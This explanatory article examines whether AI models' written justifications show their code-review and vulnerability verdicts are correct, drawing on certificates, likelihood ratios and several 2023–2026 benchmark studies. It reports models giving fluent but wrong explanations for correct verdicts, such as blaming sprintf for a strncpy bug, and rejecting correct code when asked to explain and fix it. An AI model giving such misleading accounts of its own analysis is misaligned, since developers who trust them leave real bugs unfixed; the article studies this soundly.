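# Whether an AI model's written justification can show that its answer is correct in code review and security work

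## What would it take for a justification to certify an answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the code reading that people on software teams used to do. In code review, the reader checks whether a change to a program does what it should before the change goes into use. In security work, the reader looks for flaws that an attacker could exploit. A model can do either job quickly, and it usually gives a written justification with its answer. People who act on the answer have to decide how much the justification supports it.

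Suppose a reviewer gives a model a forty-line function, and the model answers "vulnerable" with a fluent paragraph of justification. The paragraph names a variable, describes how an attacker could supply a string too long for its buffer (the block of memory that holds it), and recommends a fix. With only the one-word answer, the reviewer would have known roughly how often this model is right about such functions. The paragraph makes the reviewer feel surer, but it is harder to say whether it should, because a model that had misread the function could have written one just as fluent.

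### The parts of a report

A verdict is the model's answer in a review task, such as "vulnerable," "safe" or "meets the requirement." A justification is any text the model generates in support of its verdict. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that it writes after its answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses "justification" slightly more narrowly, for the reasoning or explanation that the user sees, excluding any hidden chain of thought. That restriction is sensible for a reviewer, who can weigh only what is on the screen.

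In security reports, a CVE is a catalogue entry for one known vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CWE is a catalogued type of weakness, and many CVEs can share one. For example, CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, in which a web page passes an attacker's script on to other people's browsers. The CWE list contains over 900 weaknesses, according to the *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the list.

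A CVE number in a justification identifies an issue but proves little by itself. The organisations that issue the numbers need "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. If they cannot decide after a good-faith effort, the CVE Program wants them to err on the side of assigning a number. Anyone may dispute an entry afterwards, and issuers can reject a published record if they find there was no vulnerability.

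The root cause is the operation and the condition that together make the code vulnerable. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as a concise causal explanation that connects the triggering condition to the vulnerable operation. It is easy to mistakenly describe the impact instead, which is what an attacker gains. MITRE separates impact language such as "execute malicious code" from weakness language such as "improper bounds check", and of these two a developer can repair only the bounds check.

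A proof of concept is a working demonstration that triggers a reported vulnerability, often a short script or a malformed file. In the pipeline that Lu and colleagues describe, an analyst spots a candidate flaw, explains it, and only then tests the explanation with an exploit or a patch. In severity scoring, CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, documentation from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, also uses "proof-of-concept" as a grade for vulnerabilities whose demonstration code is publicly available. That grade helps estimate how likely an attack is. A reviewer with a new report, however, needs a demonstration that runs on their own copy of the program.

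### Convincing, faithful, sound

People who call a justification "good" can mean quite different things. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. Much later work follows this distinction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines convincingness without regard to whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's failures, such as its reliance on a spurious correlation.

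A reviewer mostly wants a justification to be sound, meaning that its premises are true of the code and its steps support the verdict. A justification can be sound or faithful without being both. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an objectively correct explanation may still be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. A model that misread the code may also give a faithful but unsound account of its reasoning.

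In one case, Lu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a real C function with an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory outside the limits of a buffer. The cause was a call to `strncpy`, which copies a string up to a given length. The model returned the right verdict, but its explanation gave the cause as a later call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text without checking the size of its target, and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who followed that advice would probably have repaired `sprintf` and left the bug where it was.

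The explanation is unsound, but it is convincing because `sprintf` has a deservedly bad reputation. Readers can't tell from the explanation whether it is faithful, meaning whether `sprintf` really drove the verdict. This case is not a rare exception, since the same study put the share of correct verdicts with flawed reasoning at 30.3%.

The reviewer needs the justification to be sound. To establish that, someone has to open the code, confirm each premise and follow each step, which is most of the work of the review. A reviewer who does all that has used the justification as a list of places to look and has not really relied on it.

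### Evidence that comes with a checker

Some evidence takes far less work to check than to find. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and gives 83 and 97 as its factors. Anyone can confirm the claim by multiplying them, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a language model that often gets arithmetic wrong.

The pair of factors is a certificate, which is evidence that a checker can confirm without trusting whoever produced it. The definition includes the checker because two numbers certify a claim only if there is a procedure that accepts good pairs and rejects bad ones, and a reason to believe that acceptance implies the claim.

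Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, state the idea exactly. They study programs that take an input x and return, along with the output y, an extra item w. (They also call w a witness, a word that in bug-hunting usually has the narrower sense of a concrete input or run that shows a claimed behaviour occurring.) Write φ(x) for "x is a legitimate input", ψ(x, y) for "y is a correct output for x", and W(x, y, w) for the test that the checker runs. Someone then has to prove, once and for all inputs:

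φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y)

If the input is legitimate and the test passes, the output is correct. For the factors, the test checks that both are whole numbers greater than 1 and that their product is x. Once this implication holds, how the program arrived at the output y and the certificate w is "of no concern to the user". A rejection is less informative, because it does not show whether the output is wrong or w just fails to prove it. For example, a person who offers 83 and 96 has a bad certificate for a true claim.

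Some trust is still needed, because the checker can be wrong. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to verify checkers in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, they found a faulty one. It accompanied a program for finding a largest matching in a graph, which is a largest set of edges with no shared endpoints. The checker never confirmed that the edges in the answer belonged to the graph. Still, the checker fits on one page, which a person can hope to get right, while the algorithm and its implementation take up 15. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) notes that an error goes unnoticed only if the program produces a wrong output and the checker also misses the flaw in its certificate.

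A file that crashes a program can also certify the claim that the program crashes on some input, and a reviewer can check this by running the program on the file. Showing that the crash reveals a vulnerability, and that the vulnerability is the one the model's justification describes, takes further argument.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies this thinking to explanations meant for people. Suppose a model's answer is that a maze has a way through, and its explanation highlights a path. Tracing the path takes much less effort than solving the maze. Fok and Weld liken the path to the certificate of an NP-complete problem, whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very slow to find. Few explanations in the studies they survey make an answer this easy to check. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's judgement of a hotel review,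 for instance, gives the reader nothing to test the judgement against.

Fok treats verifiability as a matter of degree, which suits code review well. "Line 212 writes 300 bytes into a 256-byte buffer" is not a certificate, but a reviewer can check it by going to line 212 and counting the bytes. "The input handling is unsafe" gives the reviewer no specific line or error to check.

### How far a text moves the odds

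Most justifications are not certificates, and they may still be worth something. The usual measure of what a piece of evidence is worth is the likelihood ratio:

P(justification | verdict right) / P(justification | verdict wrong)

The likelihood ratio is how often right verdicts come with a justification of this kind, divided by how often wrong verdicts do. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a verdict is right after seeing the justification equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. The odds are the chance that the verdict is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) uses this form of the theorem to study how models revise their own probabilities.

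Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's verdicts are right 70% of the time, so 700 of 1,000 verdicts are right and 300 are wrong. Suppose also that a convincing justification accompanies 95% of the right verdicts (665) and 90% of the wrong ones (270). Of the 935 verdicts with a convincing justification, 665 are right, which is about 71%, compared with 70% of all verdicts.

Suppose the same model supplies a working demonstration with 60% of its 700 right verdicts, or 420, and with 2% of its 300 wrong ones, or 6, perhaps because the script triggers an unrelated fault. Of the 426 verdicts with a demonstration, 420 are right, or about 98.6%.

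| Evidence (invented figures) | With right verdicts | With wrong verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if present | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing text | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 71% | 54% |
| Working demonstration | 60% | 2% | 30 | 98.6% | 49% |

Even among right verdicts, the demonstration appears less often than the text, but it is evidence of correctness because it so rarely accompanies a wrong verdict. As the last column shows, when nearly every verdict comes with a convincing text, an unconvincing one is a warning sign and changes the reviewer's confidence much more than a convincing one does.

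Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so a running total is easier to keep. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses this method on reasoning traces as they unfold. Each new observation adds its log-likelihood ratio to the total, and a log-ratio near zero is weak evidence. On that scale, the convincing text adds 0.05 and the demonstration adds 3.4.

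Real figures would vary by model and task, but there is some reason to expect the lower term to be high for fluent prose. Based on tests on mathematics problems, Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation, a stage of training that pushes a model towards responses that raters prefer, makes the justifications for wrong answers look more convincing, removing cues that a reader could have used.

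This arithmetic leaves out faithfulness, and an imaginary system from Jacovi and Goldberg shows why it can. The system explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided, but users would still do better with them because the highlights differ between right and wrong answers. So an unfaithful explanation can have a high likelihood ratio. A faithful one can have a ratio close to 1 if the model's account of its reasoning sounds equally sensible when the reasoning has gone wrong.

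### One model, one witness

A model's answer and its justification come from the same source, so their agreement is not like that of two independent witnesses. If two people watch an accident from different corners and give the same account without having spoken, they support each other, because both would be wrong only if each had separately made the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues write a model's response as a pair (j, a), justification and answer, that the model produces as one sample. If the model wrongly takes a length check to cover a certain case, that misreading can produce both the verdict "safe" and a lucid paragraph about the length check.

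The `sprintf` case may be an example of this. If the explanation was faithful, the model called the function vulnerable because it misread the `sprintf` call, and the verdict was right only because the function had a different flaw, in its `strncpy` call. If a developer fixed the `strncpy` call, left `sprintf` alone and asked again, the same misreading would lead the model to call the function vulnerable when it no longer was.

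A reasoning trace written before the answer is not much better evidence that the answer is correct. The trace may shape the answer, so their agreement is even less surprising than when the justification is written afterward.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied when the pieces of evidence vary independently of one another, both among right verdicts and among wrong ones. Without that independence, multiplying can repeat the mistake of counting one witness twice. In the earlier invented example, if the reviewer asked the model for ten explanations and found all ten convincing, multiplying the odds by 1.06 ten times would raise confidence from 70% to about 80%. But if all ten rest on one reading of the code, so that they convince or fail together, they provide no more evidence than one explanation, and confidence should stay at 71%.

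A written justification gives the reviewer something to test, which the bare word "vulnerable" does not. If it names a line and a condition, the reviewer can check it against evidence from outside the model by reading that line or running the program. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds a protocol on this point. Under the protocol, an answer that only clarifies the model's argument can guide later questions but does not count towards acceptance. A passed check counts only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however the model answers.

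### A bug exists, or no bug exists

One example is enough to show that a program is vulnerable, because "vulnerable" means only that at least one input or sequence of events makes the program do something an attacker can exploit. "Safe" means that no such input or sequence exists. No example can show this, because a run in which the program behaves correctly doesn't rule out an exploit in another run.

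The same asymmetry appears in the small cases. The factors 83 and 97 show that 8,051 is not prime. No single division shows that 8,053 is prime; the plain method is to try all 24 primes up to 89. In the maze, as Fok observes, an illegal path does not rule out a legal one elsewhere.

Programmers know this point from a remark about testing by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recalls that Dijkstra allowed exceptions. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, someone can try them all, but this is practical only when the number of inputs is small. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take over 580 years.

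However, a certificate can also show that something does not exist. For example, the claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 implies that no larger number divides both. Alkassar and colleagues use this problem as their running example. The certificate is a pair of integers s and t such that 6 = s·48 + t·18, in this case −1 and 3. The checker confirms the sum and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides 48 and 18 also divides −1·48 + 3·18, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. This general argument lets two integers rule out every larger number. For code, a formal proof can provide the general argument, but it needs a specification, a statement of what the code is supposed to do or never do.

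Short of a proof, a reviewer can sample. The theory here comes from interactive proofs, in which a prover of unlimited power tries to convince a verifier of limited means. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the two requirements: completeness, meaning that the verifier almost always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and soundness, meaning that the verifier almost always rejects a false claim whatever the prover does. (Soundness in this sense belongs to the checking procedure and not to a piece of text.)

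Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists J requirements in advance, such as "these two sessions share a speaker and must not overlap", then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against fixed records. A single failure is enough to reject the schedule, but accepting it takes more checks. If one requirement fails, a random draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/J, which is 95% for a list of 20. To keep the chance of accepting a schedule with a conflict at or below 5%, the organiser would need 59 passes in a row, so checking the whole list once would be better. The protocol also allows for human error, and if the organiser might get up to one check in ten wrong, the required number of passes rises to 66.

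That guarantee depends on two conditions, and a reviewer who reads a paragraph supporting the answer "safe" usually has neither. First, the organiser writes the list before the conversation begins, so the model's answers can't change what gets checked. A reviewer who inspects only the lines the paragraph cites has let the model choose the sample. Second, the list is short enough that a random draw has a real chance of hitting the fault. By contrast, if a function of two 32-bit integers fails on a single pair of values, a million random tests will almost certainly all pass.

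## How often does a correct security verdict come with a wrong explanation?

In December 2023, Ullah, Han and colleagues reported in *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* that language models often gave incorrect reasons for vulnerabilities they had correctly identified. Using the SecLLMHolmes test framework, they tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, on 228 pieces of code and compared both the answers and the reasons with references. Renaming functions or variables could make even the strongest models answer wrongly in 26% of cases, and adding library functions could do so in 17%. All eight models also tended to call code vulnerable after developers had fixed the flaw.

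"Often" is too vague to help a reviewer much, and those models are now very old. Lu and colleagues reported the 30.3% quoted earlier in 2026, but that figure depends a good deal on what they counted.

### Where the 30.3% comes from

Lu and colleagues tested ten models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on 228 code samples. The samples came from 114 real vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, and each vulnerability supplied the code before and after the developers' patch. Each sample included related code, such as the functions that call it. Each model was given each sample twice, with different prompts. The basic prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable. The guided prompt named a weakness type, such as an out-of-bounds read, and asked whether the code had it. Both prompts required a verdict and a root cause in separate fields.

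Grading the root causes required a reference explanation for each vulnerability. GPT-5 wrote these from the CVE description, the patch and the developers' discussions, sometimes with screenshots from bug reports. For 100 of the 114 vulnerabilities, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's version, and their conclusions matched it every time. GPT-5 had marked the evidence for the other 14 as conflicting or insufficient, and people determined those causes.

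GPT-5 also served as the model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. It compared each stated root cause with the reference and returned "match" or "mismatch". An explanation could match even if it was worded differently from the reference. It was a mismatch if it blamed the wrong variable, function or check, or if it was a generic remark with no basis in the code. Experts reviewed 400 of the 4,560 gradings and found that, of those, 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches were wrong.

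Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 came with a mismatched root cause: 34.6% (406 of 1,172) with the basic prompt and 26.1% (319 of 1,222) with the guided prompt, which named the weakness type. Naming the type probably helps by narrowing the search, but someone reviewing unfamiliar code usually doesn't know it in advance. With the basic prompt, Grok 4 gave a mismatched cause for 30.5% of its correct verdicts (39 of 128), so small models alone do not account for the result.

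### What the figure counts

The ten models together gave correct verdicts 52.5% of the time in this test, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the samples were vulnerable. A model that calls every sample vulnerable gets all the vulnerable ones right, whatever explanation it gives. Llama 3.1 8B came close to this with the basic prompt, flagging over 80% of the vulnerable samples but giving the right cause for fewer than 10%. Lucky guesses would therefore be expected to account for some of the 725 mismatches, and a more accurate model should produce fewer of them.

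The 2,394 correct verdicts include some "safe" ones. Each prompt produced only 1,140 outputs on vulnerable code, but one prompt had 1,172 correct verdicts and the other had 1,222, so at least 32 and 82 of these, respectively, must be "safe" verdicts on patched code. A correct "safe" verdict has no bug to explain, and the scoring scheme of Lu and colleagues doesn't grade its reasoning. Someone reading vulnerability reports wants to know how often a correct "vulnerable" verdict comes with a wrong explanation, and that rate is probably higher than the rate across all correct verdicts.

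Grok 4's results give a rough idea of how much higher. Its detection F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of the vulnerabilities that it finds), was around 60% to 65%. Grok 4 gave 128 correct verdicts out of 228, so an F1 in that range means that 75 to 93 of the correct verdicts were "vulnerable". If all 39 mismatches were among those, Grok 4 had the wrong cause in 42% to 52% of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts. The true share may be lower, because the judge ran on every output and may have marked some correct "safe" verdicts as mismatches too.

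Correcting for the judge's own errors would instead lower the 30.3%, to about 29% if its error rates are the same for correct verdicts as for all verdicts. But its mistakes may be concentrated among correct verdicts, because about three-quarters of all the mismatches came with wrong verdicts, where a mismatch is usually easy to see. If every mismatch that the judge reported wrongly in the experts' sample came with a correct verdict, the share would drop to about 21%.

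Some explanations that don't match the reference may still be correct, because a function can have a second, undocumented flaw, and a model gets no credit for describing it accurately. GPT-5 also had a role in both the references and the grading, so if it introduced a misunderstanding into a reference, its grading would probably not catch it. This is less likely to be a problem for the 114 vulnerabilities in the test, because the researchers diagnosed them independently.

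A match shows only that the model identified the right root cause. The judge did not grade the intermediate steps, so a model could misread much of the function and still match. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) audited the explanations more closely in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* and found that 19% to 34% of the responses from four recent models relied on unverifiable claims about code or conventions outside the input.

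### Patched code and rewritten code

Every vulnerable sample has a patched version, so Lu and colleagues could test whether a model understood both. A model passes a pair if its reasoning matches the reference for both versions. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 passed fewer than 30% of the pairs.

The pass rate of under 30% that Lu and colleagues report is a share of all pairs of vulnerable and patched code, including those where the model never understood the bug. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a model which has correctly identified a vulnerability fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. For example, a model that explained half of the vulnerable versions correctly and passed 29% of the pairs would have handled the patch correctly in 58% of the cases where it had understood the bug. The low pass rate is still bad news for a developer who applies a fix and asks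 the same model whether the problem is gone.

Their other test changed how the code looked but not how it behaved. It used 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of artificial programs with known flaws. The researchers removed comments and names that gave the flaw away, renamed variables, inserted code that never runs, and made other such changes. They left the lines that cause the vulnerability unchanged, compiled every program, and checked by hand that its meaning was the same.

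This test used reasoning F1, which counts a vulnerability as found only if the model also names its cause. With the basic prompt, the average fell by 26.7 percentage points, from about 53% to about 27%, a loss of about half. With the guided prompt, it fell by 14.5 points. The paper gives these drops as percentages, but its scores for the individual models show that they are percentage points.

The effect varied widely. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69% to 23%, while QwQ-32B, a model trained to write out long reasoning, fell only from 89% to 72%. With the guided prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 51% to 58%, and its output showed that it had recognised the inserted changes. Renaming variables should not affect a reader who follows the data through a program, so when a model's explanation becomes wrong after a renaming, its earlier correct explanation probably relied partly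 on a familiar-looking pattern.

### How the explanations go wrong

Lu and colleagues read their sample of 400 explanations and sorted the flawed ones into 12 failure modes in four groups.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Focus | Analysing a part of the code that has nothing to do with the vulnerability |
| Code structure and meaning | Misreading how data moves; misreading which paths the program can take; misreading the logic within one function; misreading what happens across function calls |
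| Logic | Ignoring counter-evidence; taking a superficial feature for the cause; starting from a false assumption; contradicting itself |
| Text generation | Inventing code that isn't there; building far-fetched attacks from weak clues; repeating generic remarks |

In the `sprintf` case described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not one of the ten models in the main test, seems to have mistaken a superficial feature for the cause. `strncpy` copies text until it reaches either a zero byte, which marks the end of text in C, or its length limit. If the source text has no zero byte and the limit is greater than the size of the memory that holds the text, `strncpy` reads past the end of that memory. Here this could happen in the part of the function that handles AF_UNIX connections, which link programs on the same machine.

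The model wrote that `strncpy` "partially mitigates overflow". A length limit can protect the buffer that receives the copy, but the bug was a read beyond the end of the source. A team misled by this explanation would probably replace `sprintf` with `snprintf`, which takes a size limit. The program would compile and the change would look like sensible hardening, so the team might close the report without fixing the bug.

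A false assumption can be harder to notice, because nothing in the visible code contradicts it. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) describes a Python function that publishes a draft document. Before publishing, the function checks whether the user may publish in general, but not whether they may publish that particular draft. The default policy elsewhere in the project allows any user to publish, and an attacker can select the draft by its identifier. A model that assumes the permission check covers the particular draft will call the function safe and cite a real line of code as its reason.

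Ignoring counter-evidence is a simpler mistake. For instance, the model reports that a copy can overflow a buffer but overlooks a check a few lines above that rules out long inputs. Lu and colleagues found 109 errors of this type in the output of DeepSeek-V3 alone. They counted with GPT-5's help, and its classifications agreed fairly well with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

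Comprehension and logic errors outnumbered text-generation errors for every model. Grok 4 invented code in 21 cases. A reviewer who only confirms that the variables and calls in an explanation exist will therefore miss most of the errors. The mistakes also tend to build on one another, as when a model misreads which branch the program takes and then draws a conclusion that would be reasonable if that reading were correct.

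### Newer models and whole repositories

All ten models in the main test date from 2025 or earlier, and they saw only the code the researchers had selected. Sun and Meng tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 on 100 Python vulnerabilities and their patches. Each model worked once from the function alone and once with a helper model that could search the repository, which holds all the project's files. Sun and Meng graded explanations only for correct "vulnerable" verdicts, so their rates avoid the mixed denominator. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and in a sample of 50 cases it agreed with one security researcher 96% of the time and with another 94%.

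*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched versions. The models could search the repository and had to name the exact statements that an attacker could exploit. A vulnerable function counted as correctly explained if at least one confirmed statement was in a reference list and a model judge accepted the explanation for it. Opus 5.5 helped prepare the list with access to the patch and the CVE description, and two of the researchers then verified the entries for every function.

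The table shows the number of correct "vulnerable" verdicts in each test and how many of them lacked a correct explanation. Some counts were calculated from the published rates.

| Study and set-up | Model | Correct "vulnerable" verdicts | Without a correct explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Meng, function alone | GPT-5.2 | 42 | 11 | 26% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 54 | 25 | 46% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 16 | 41% |
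| Sun and Meng, with repository search | GPT-5.2 | 53 | 17 | 32% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 59 | 27 | 46% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 44 | 55% |
| Pinzger and colleagues, with repository search | Claude Opus 5.5 (extra-high effort) | 187 | 41 | 22% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 117 | 31 | 26% |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 167 | 54 | 32% |
| | Qwen 3.8 | 83 | 31 | 37% |

The two studies used different code and different rules, so they can be compared only roughly. In Sun and Meng's study, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 41 more correct verdicts when it had access to the repository, but only 13 more correct explanations, and the share of patched functions it wrongly flagged rose from 32% to 45%. The extra code evidently helped the model more with suspecting the right functions than with working out what was wrong with them. When the models' reasoning was wrong, they often blamed "insufficient input validation", whatever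 the actual weakness was.

The 22% for Opus 5.5 depends partly on a strict rule about location. Pinzger and colleagues also scored the models under a more lenient rule, which accepts an explanation of the right cause even if it points to a different line. Their published scores for that rule imply that about 168 of the 187 verdicts, or 90%, had an acceptable explanation. Under either rule, though, a function counts if it has one good explanation, and Opus 5.5 usually gave more than one explanation per function. It confirmed 450 statements as exploitable in the 200 vulnerable functions, and only 230 of those received credit under the strict rule.

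When a model picked a statement from the reference list, the judge accepted its explanation 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Most errors came from picking the wrong statement. A developer who receives three reports about one function can't tell from the text which one describes the real flaw.

Newer models still flag patched code as vulnerable. Opus 5.5 judged at least one statement to be exploitable in 54% of the patched functions, although its instructions required it to gather evidence for every verdict. Some of these alarms may concern real flaws that nobody has documented. But vulnerable functions are much rarer in ordinary code than in a test where they make up half of the samples. Pinzger and colleagues estimate that if 3% of functions were vulnerable, a developer would have to inspect about 25 flagged functions to find one that the model had flagged for the right reason.

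In both of these studies, the model starts with a function that someone has already picked out. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models a whole repository and the description of a weakness type, and asked which files contained the vulnerability. The best system reached an F1 of 0.229, measured against the files that the eventual patch changed. In 38.4% of the 500 tasks, no model named a correct file. The benchmark does not grade explanations, but a model that names the wrong files has little chance of explaining the right bug.

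### Studies that found better explanations

Lu and colleagues got more encouraging results with Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that fetch the code they need from the repository. On a separate set of 114 samples, the agents reached reasoning F1 scores of 78% and 81%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% when simply asked for a verdict and its reasoning. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and it doesn't separate the effect of repository access from that of the underlying model.

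In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human raters scored explanations from four smaller commercial models from 0 to 2 on correctness and comprehensiveness. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.94, and only 1.2% of its correctness scores were zero, compared with 6.1% for GPT-5 Mini. The models that were worse at finding vulnerabilities also made more mistakes in explaining them, so the two abilities seem to improve together.

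In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers read 210 explanations by GPT-5.4, seven for each of 30 functions. One rated 97.6% of them fully correct and the other 99.5%. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, a smaller and older model, the figures were 58% and 66%.

These reviewers judged whether the analysis was factually correct about the code, which is an easier test than naming the one documented cause of a vulnerability. An explanation can describe a function accurately and still miss the flaw, as with the `sprintf` explanation, whose central claim was true. High marks for factual accuracy therefore don't contradict the error rates in the table, especially since the studies used different models and code.

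Most of the rates in this section are based on verdicts that researchers already knew were right. A reviewer reading a new report has the explanation but doesn't know whether the verdict is right. *Taxi* (2026) provides figures for that situation, from 1,546 "vulnerable" verdicts by AI agents built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. A separate model sorted the verdicts by whether the agent had shown a path by which an attacker's input could reach the flagged code, or only that a risky pattern was present. Verdicts were right 18% of the time when the agent had shown a path and 9% of the time when it had not. This difference is a good reason to start with the reports that show a path, even though more than four in five of them were wrong.

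## Does asking a model to explain its code review make the review more accurate?

A model could reasonably be expected to judge code more carefully if it has to explain its verdict. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, trace this expectation to research on chain-of-thought prompting, which found that models solve complex problems better when they write out intermediate steps. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) acted on the same expectation in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, where they used a model to sort tens of thousands of review comments into categories. They made it justify each choice, partly to improve its accuracy and partly to see whether it was guessing.

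There is good evidence that models judge code more accurately when they reason at length before answering. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), models that do this clearly outperformed models that don't, which scored below 60% where guessing would score 50%. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen 3 models scored about 10 percentage points higher with such reasoning than without it, though it tested general judging tasks and not code review.

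In these tests, the reasoning came before the verdict. Many review prompts instead call for an explanation after the verdict, which is too late to improve it. The request for an explanation can still affect the verdict, because the model processes the whole prompt before it answers.

### One set of tasks, three prompts

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured the effect of asking a model to explain its code review. They used over 700 short Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct solution and a buggy one, so the researchers could count both false rejections of correct code and false acceptances of buggy code.

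Five models judged every solution without running it, using three prompts. The first asked only for a yes-or-no answer on whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for a brief explanation after the verdict. The third, the "full" prompt, also asked the model to follow any "no" answer with an explanation that referred to particular lines or behaviours, and then to fix the code.

The table gives the results for the two larger collections. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of correct solutions that the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of buggy solutions that it accepted.

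| Collection | Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
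| MBPP | GPT-4o | 35.9 / 3.7 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 87.9 / near 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 55.7 / 6.9 | 62.3 / 5.4 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7 / 10.3 | 35.1 / 11.1 | 39.6 / 7.7 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 / 3.6 | 91.9 / 0.4 | 88.2 / 1.9 |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9 / 5.3 | 47.8 / 7.1 | 74.3 / 4.3 |

Each task has one correct and one buggy solution, so the average of the two error rates is the overall share of wrong verdicts. The full prompt produced a larger share of wrong verdicts than asking for just a verdict, for all five models on all three collections. Asking for an explanation alone lowered accuracy in nine of the 15 combinations of model and collection and raised it by less than 6 points in each of the other six.

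Jin and Chen published only totals, not individual verdicts, but the totals imply that many verdicts flipped. GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct HumanEval solutions when asked only for a verdict and 120 with the full prompt, so at least 77 correct solutions (47%) must have gone from accepted to rejected. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, which is over half of all the correct solutions, while its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none.

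The full prompt made a "no" from GPT-4o much weaker evidence of a bug. With the verdict-only prompt, the model rejected 97.6% of the buggy HumanEval solutions and 26.2% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.7. With the full prompt, it rejected all of the buggy solutions and 73.2% of the correct ones, a ratio of 1.4. If one function in ten were buggy, 29% of its rejections would be right with the verdict-only prompt and 13% with the full prompt. A team that most wants to avoid missing bugs might still prefer the full prompt, because it made a "yes" stronger evidence that the code was correct. GPT-4o accepted none of the buggy solutions with that prompt, though it accepted only about a quarter of the correct ones.

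### Over-correction

Jin and Chen call this tendency to find fault with correct code "over-correction". According to them, a model that has to justify its verdict and repair the code starts to assume the code has a defect.

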